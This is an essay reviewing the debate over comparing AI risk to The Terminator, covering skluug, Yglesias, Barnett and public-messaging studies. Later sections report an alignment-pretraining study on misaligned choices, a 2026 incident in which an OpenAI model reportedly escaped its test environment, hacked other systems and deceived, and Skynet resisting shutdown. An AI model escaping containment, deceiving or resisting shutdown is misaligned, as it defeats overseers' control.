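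As Englander said, this is personal testimony. His audience was also unusual, because he talked mainly to people who build systems for the military, space exploration and public health, and who already expect that nobody will use a system unless it is extremely reliable. He thought researchers at a commercial startup might be much harder to convince. One reader had also found people quick to agree, but said that as far as they could tell, nobody had changed what they did as a result. Englander replied that he had seen people become more interested in joining or promoting AI safety projects.

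In Skluug's model conversation, as in Englander's practice, the listener brings up the film. The listener asks "Like Terminator?" and the advocate answers "Basically". The listener then asks about the nuclear launch codes, so the correction answers a question they already have, whereas an advocate who starts with "No" has to correct the listener's picture of AI risk before offering another. This works only if the listener stays to ask the second question. Mauricio's busy official may leave after "Basically", picturing a robot and not interested in hearing more. The follow-up raises the opposite concern, that the listener leaves after "No" with nothing in mind.

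### Experts or the public?

Which of these losses matters more depends on whom advocates need to persuade, which the follow-up connects to how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. Skluug imagined five levels of difficulty. At the easiest, the people who build advanced AI solve the problem themselves. The second level also requires money from non-profits and academia, which skluug thought described the effort in 2022. The third requires significant public investment, like green energy subsidies, the fourth requires massive public investment, like the Apollo programme, and the fifth requires divine intervention.

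If private money and a few hundred specialists are enough, advocates can concentrate on engineers and follow Mauricio's advice. But voters would have to support the spending on something like the Apollo programme, so they would need an explanation they could follow. Skluug was writing with this second case in mind, and complained that Piper's interview contained no moment that might make a listener think "holy shit, this is a big deal". Skluug suggested that one such reaction may be worth more than ten people saying that it seems reasonable.

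Skluug was encouraged by the enormous public support for action on climate change, which skluug considered much more abstract than the threat of AI killing everyone. But in the follow-up, skluug also noted that the public became interested in climate change after experts had reached a consensus, and experts had not yet reached one on existential risk from AI. If expert agreement has to come first, a mass appeal "could be jumping the gun".

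Skluug replied that experts are members of the public too. Many of them hesitate to work on the problem because it would seem strange to their friends and family, and they can't explain instrumental convergence to everyone they meet at a party. They need a short version, and skluug expected any short version to look a lot like famous science fiction. This is a good argument about social situations, but it doesn't help much with Mauricio's sceptical engineer, who hasn't yet decided whether the problem is real and doesn't need to explain it to anyone.

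In a later comment, skluug sided more firmly with the public, arguing that effective altruists underrated mass mobilisation. This meant building a broad consensus that a problem needs solving, then directing collective resources at it. Skluug thought it had probably not been underrated before the movement had billionaires' money, but that wider support became more valuable once the movement had about as much as a few private donors could give. Skluug also found it "kind of ridiculous" that a person could only help with an unsolved problem by changing careers when most people had barely heard of the problem.

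In the follow-up, skluug had pictured voters approving government money. In the comment, skluug returned to climate change but said that mobilisation in the United States had mostly not come through national policy. Widespread understanding of the problem had instead led to heavy investment in green technology. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for AI. People worried about the climate can buy solar panels or electric cars, and companies can make money selling them, but there is no obvious product for people worried about AI to buy.

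## How has the argument been taken up, disputed and tested since?

Yglesias, whose question to Piper had started the argument, sided with skluug in an April 2022 Slow Boring essay, five weeks after skluug's post. He had recently met a student who wanted to work on AI safety and complained that most of his classmates at a top school weren't thinking about the subject. Yglesias thought the problem was serious but had struggled to find anything useful to write about it. The films gave him a way to approach the subject, because people like talking about them.

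### Yglesias's version

Skluug's model answer made an exception only for time travel, while Yglesias also made one for the androids. In his sample conversation for Slow Boring, a stranger asks an AI safety researcher "Like the Terminator?" and the researcher answers "Basically!" The researcher immediately adds that nobody is worried about androids with shotguns, and that the worry is a defence system that decides humanity is the real threat. Skluug was content to leave corrections until the listener asked for them. Yglesias's version is one sentence longer, but it seems better because it addresses the complaint that "yes, like Terminator" leaves people picturing a robot.

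Yglesias also used the films to explain why competition between militaries keeps people from simply deciding not to build Skynet. He thought the same competition would defeat Sarah Connor's sabotage. In his view, an American ban on AI research would give China the lead, and a rule against harming humans is no use to an army that wants machines for killing people. William Gibson's novels have a police force that stops anyone from creating a general AI, but Yglesias couldn't see how a country would set one up without disarming unilaterally. He concluded that somebody would have to solve the technical problem of making a superintelligence safe.

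That conclusion doesn't account for a possible agreement between the rivals. In the focus groups behind Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), some conservative men also worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

Yglesias's essay is less convincing where it takes the annoyance of "complacent" researchers as good evidence that the worried ones should embrace the films. He quoted a BBC article on the "misplaced fears" that films such as *The Terminator* can generate, much as *Jaws* did about sharks. In it Edward Grefenstette, a research scientist at Facebook, dismissed the idea of an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI, saying "that's not going to happen".

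But people worried about AI were annoyed too. Yudkowsky had told Harris that people on all sides were sick of Terminator pictures, and skluug quoted him in the post that Yglesias was recommending. If the sceptics' irritation is a reason to use the films, the worried side's irritation is presumably a reason not to. The case for using them is stronger if it rests on the sceptics' belief that the films make the public afraid of AI. Opponents often have a fair idea of what is hurting them, but they can be wrong, and only a test on members of the public would show whether the sceptics were right.

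Yglesias said he still didn't know whether he agreed with the student, because he wasn't sure that public awareness mattered. Skluug had admitted to doubting this too at the end of the original post. If mass communication does matter, Yglesias argued, people should worry less about whether science fiction gets the technical details right, and perhaps make more of it. He suggested filming Isaac Asimov's *The Caves of Steel*, whose robots obey the laws of robotics. A hit would give journalists a reason to explain why the laws wouldn't work.

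The later Motte thread, *In considering runaway AGI scenarios, is Terminator all that inaccurate?*, is an example of the film leading to a real discussion of alignment. The poster bought a cheap Terminator video game, rewatched the films, mentioned them to a friend and was referred to skluug's essay. Commenters were soon discussing whether a superintelligent Skynet could trust its own subordinates, and whether two identical paperclip-making machines would turn each other into paperclips. However, the poster already spent "a lot of time thinking about AI-risk", so the thread doesn't show how the film would affect a newcomer.

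### Barnett's objection to analogies

Matthew Barnett made the broadest criticism in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), which collected ten comparisons that people had used for AI risk. Wiblin had compared understanding future AI to predicting octopuses from sea snails, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had compared AI takeover to nuclear war. The tenth was skluug's "AI risk is like Terminator!" Barnett accepted that comparisons can help explain an unfamiliar idea, but he objected that people mistake them for arguments and that they tend to "plant a detailed-yet-false picture in the audience's mind", even if the speaker never meant to offer a model of how AI works.

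Barnett's clearest example was a comparison, passed on by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when young and still tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. People raise both animals, and the choice between them largely determines the conclusion. He thought the chimpanzee showed that misalignment is possible, but saw no reason to prefer it to the retriever as a guide to how likely misalignment is.

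Barnett then gave his own picture, which he said was not an argument. He expected companies to shape AIs deliberately for human roles, train them on human data and select them for trustworthiness. He also expected gradual progress and increasing regulation. David Manheim replied that Barnett had no explicit model behind this "straightforward extrapolation" either, and that it was "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". Chris Leong thought most people need something concrete, and suggested that writers pair each analogy with a plausible rival and explain where AI falls between them. This is a good suggestion for an essay, but it would be hard to follow in a quick reply to someone who asks "Like Terminator?"

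Skluug replied in February 2024, agreeing that analogies are poor tools for understanding anything deeply but defending them as a quick template for people who have never thought about a subject. Skluug also denied that the Terminator comparison belonged on the list. Most of the other items compare AI to something that isn't AI, such as an octopus or a virus, whereas *The Terminator* is about an AI going rogue, so skluug considered it a portrayal of the concern itself. Skluug added that the point had been less that advocates should "proactively tell people" about the likeness than that people would notice it on their own and it made no sense to contradict them.

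This is narrower than what skluug wrote in 2022. The title did say "stop saying it's not", and the main example was an answer to a question. But skluug also complained that advocates "seem allergic to utilizing this momentum" from popular culture, and recommended conveying the importance of AI risk by saying "that it's like the famous movie where humanity is almost wiped out". An advocate who followed that advice would bring up the film without being asked.

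The narrower advice is easier to defend, partly because people do seem to think of films unprompted. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that this happens because people judge a new problem by whatever examples come to mind, and history contains very few cases of a new technology threatening to end the world. He mentioned the rapper Snoop Dogg, who had heard about Hinton's warnings and wondered whether we were in a movie.

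But Drezner was answering the cryptographer Matthew Green, who had described part of the AI safety community as "people who saw Terminator too many times". Green had noticed the likeness on his own, as skluug predicted, and used it to criticize them.

The 2024 reply answers part of Barnett's criticism. If the listener already has Skynet in mind, an advocate who says "Basically" fails to correct that idea but didn't introduce it. Calling the film a literal portrayal helps much less. A story can be about the right subject and still be wrong about it, and a two-hour film has far more details to get wrong than a remark about a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees are also real, whereas Skynet's attack on humanity was invented for a script.

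The choice of film is also as selective as the choice of animal. The counterpart to the golden retriever is the reprogrammed android in *Terminator 2*, which spends most of the film loyally protecting a boy. Someone who expects AI to turn out well could call that a literal portrayal too.

Barnett's objection doesn't undermine skluug's two premises, because they concern only what *may* happen, and Barnett accepted comparisons as a way to show that something is possible. The objection does apply if a listener takes the film as evidence that the disaster is likely, and skluug rather encourages that by writing "just like in the movies" in the last lines of the post.

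Repeating the story may also do harm in another way, because language models learn from much of the same text that people read. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and measured how often they chose misaligned actions on a set of test questions. Removing most writing about AI from the training data, including fictional villains such as HAL, cut the rate from 45% to 31%, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut it to 9%. Adding documents about misaligned AIs raised the rate only to 51%, and did not raise it on questions those documents didn't cover. The results therefore favour telling more stories about well-behaved AIs over suppressing stories about misaligned ones.

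### Testing the message

Under the original post, the commenter timunderwood proposed that effective altruists stop guessing about public relations and test their messages, either by working with marketing companies or by learning to run focus groups themselves. MaxRa was sceptical, believing that the main audience for AI risk was fairly smart people, who will say in long posts or conversations whether an argument makes sense to them. This is true of people who reply, but the dispute is about people who roll their eyes and close the page.

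At the time, the evidence on both sides was mostly anecdotal. Englander cited his conversations with engineers, and skluug cited a friend who had explained AI risk to his mother, who replied, "yeah, that makes sense."

The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young had already run a relevant experiment in 2018, when they studied the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". The campaigners hoped the phrase would attract attention, and their opponents accused them of using pop culture to frighten people. Carpenter and Young explained in Good Authority that both sides assumed they knew how Americans would react.

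Carpenter and Young asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, to test whether thinking about the films changed those views. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference. Neither the label nor the order of the questions significantly changed views across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they answered the film questions first.

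This counts against Yglesias's inference, because the opponents of a campaign complained about science fiction that probably wasn't doing them any harm. It is also mildly reassuring for skluug, because the reminder didn't make people take the issue less seriously. But asking people which films they have seen is a much weaker prompt than an expert saying "Yes. That is for real." The respondents were also judging weapons that governments might choose to build, which are easier to believe in than a machine that exterminates humanity. And heavy viewers may differ from everybody else because people who already worry about robots like watching films about them.

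More recent tests have dealt with AI risk directly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. The survey used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups.

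The method forces respondents to choose between messages, so a message that comes last can still persuade people. The result shows that Americans would sooner act over jobs than over extinction, which matters for the kind of mass campaign skluug had in mind. But it doesn't show how best to talk about extinction, which an advocate has to do when someone asks, "Like Terminator?"

Trippenbach and colleagues argued that *The Terminator* and similar stories help audiences understand catastrophic risks, but that their killer robots and charismatic heroes make AI takeover seem to belong with "superhero villains". They didn't test these claims. They also accepted that films can move the public, and cited *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war. They thought it worked because its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many people remembered the bombing of their own cities, whereas nobody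 has a comparable memory of an AI takeover.

The closest thing to a test of skluug's advice came in the summer of 2026, when Engagious ran its focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to register their reactions to a script. The first version tried to establish the danger by quoting warnings from three heads of AI companies, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Between the rounds, full details emerged of an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story, which gave an example of what had sounded like conjecture, and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Most respondents hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

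The second script also acknowledged the "science fiction" and "Hollywood" side of AI risk, which is close to skluug's advice to admit how the idea sounds. Respondents began naming films, including *2001*, *Maximum Overdrive* and *The Terminator*. The admission evidently didn't ruin the message, as many advocates had feared it would. But Engagious also added the incident, which it credited with making catastrophic risks plausible, and replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with the more successful one that AI is dehumanising. We therefore can't tell from the groups whether mentioning Hollywood helped, did nothing or slightly weakened a script that the other changes had made stronger. We also can't tell whether people notice the likeness unprompted because, as Engagious pointed out, the script may have put films in their minds.

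None of these studies tests the Terminator comparison. To test it, researchers would need to give two groups the same explanation of AI risk, starting with "Basically" for one group and "No" for the other. This experiment would be cheap compared with the studies above.

The studies hint that a film might help when its audience can connect the story to a real event. Ord's asteroid films came out after a comet had hit Jupiter, *The Day After* came out after Hiroshima, and the Engagious respondents heard about a real escape as well as Hollywood. Three cases this different don't establish much, but if the pattern holds, skluug's advice was premature in 2022 and is better now.

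### Does "hardly anyone" care?

Skluug's imagined answer to Yglesias ended with the claim that "right now hardly anyone cares or is trying to do anything to prevent it." Part of the case for using a famous film was that the problem badly needed attention.

Trippenbach and colleagues report that in polls from 2023 and 2025, around 60% of the public did say they were concerned about losing control of AI. But saying so takes little effort, and in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Other polls found that the public considers an AI catastrophe unlikely, and internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after well-publicised warnings. Skluug's claim was therefore wrong about concern but still fairly accurate about priorities in 2025. These surveys all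 came before the Hugging Face incident, which may have changed how people would answer.

The second half of the claim, that hardly anyone is trying to do anything, has held up less well. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in Congress. In a statement quoted in Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, Lieu said the bill addresses the problem of an advanced model that has "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", and he gave the Hugging Face incident as his example. The Engagious script also recommended a compulsory kill switch.

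In *Terminator 2*, Skynet launches its missiles when its operators try to pull the plug, so anyone who remembers the film already knows the main objection to relying on a kill switch. In Slow Boring, Yglesias took the scene to mean that people must worry about the design of a dangerous AI before they create it, because trying to disable it afterwards "could be the end of the story."
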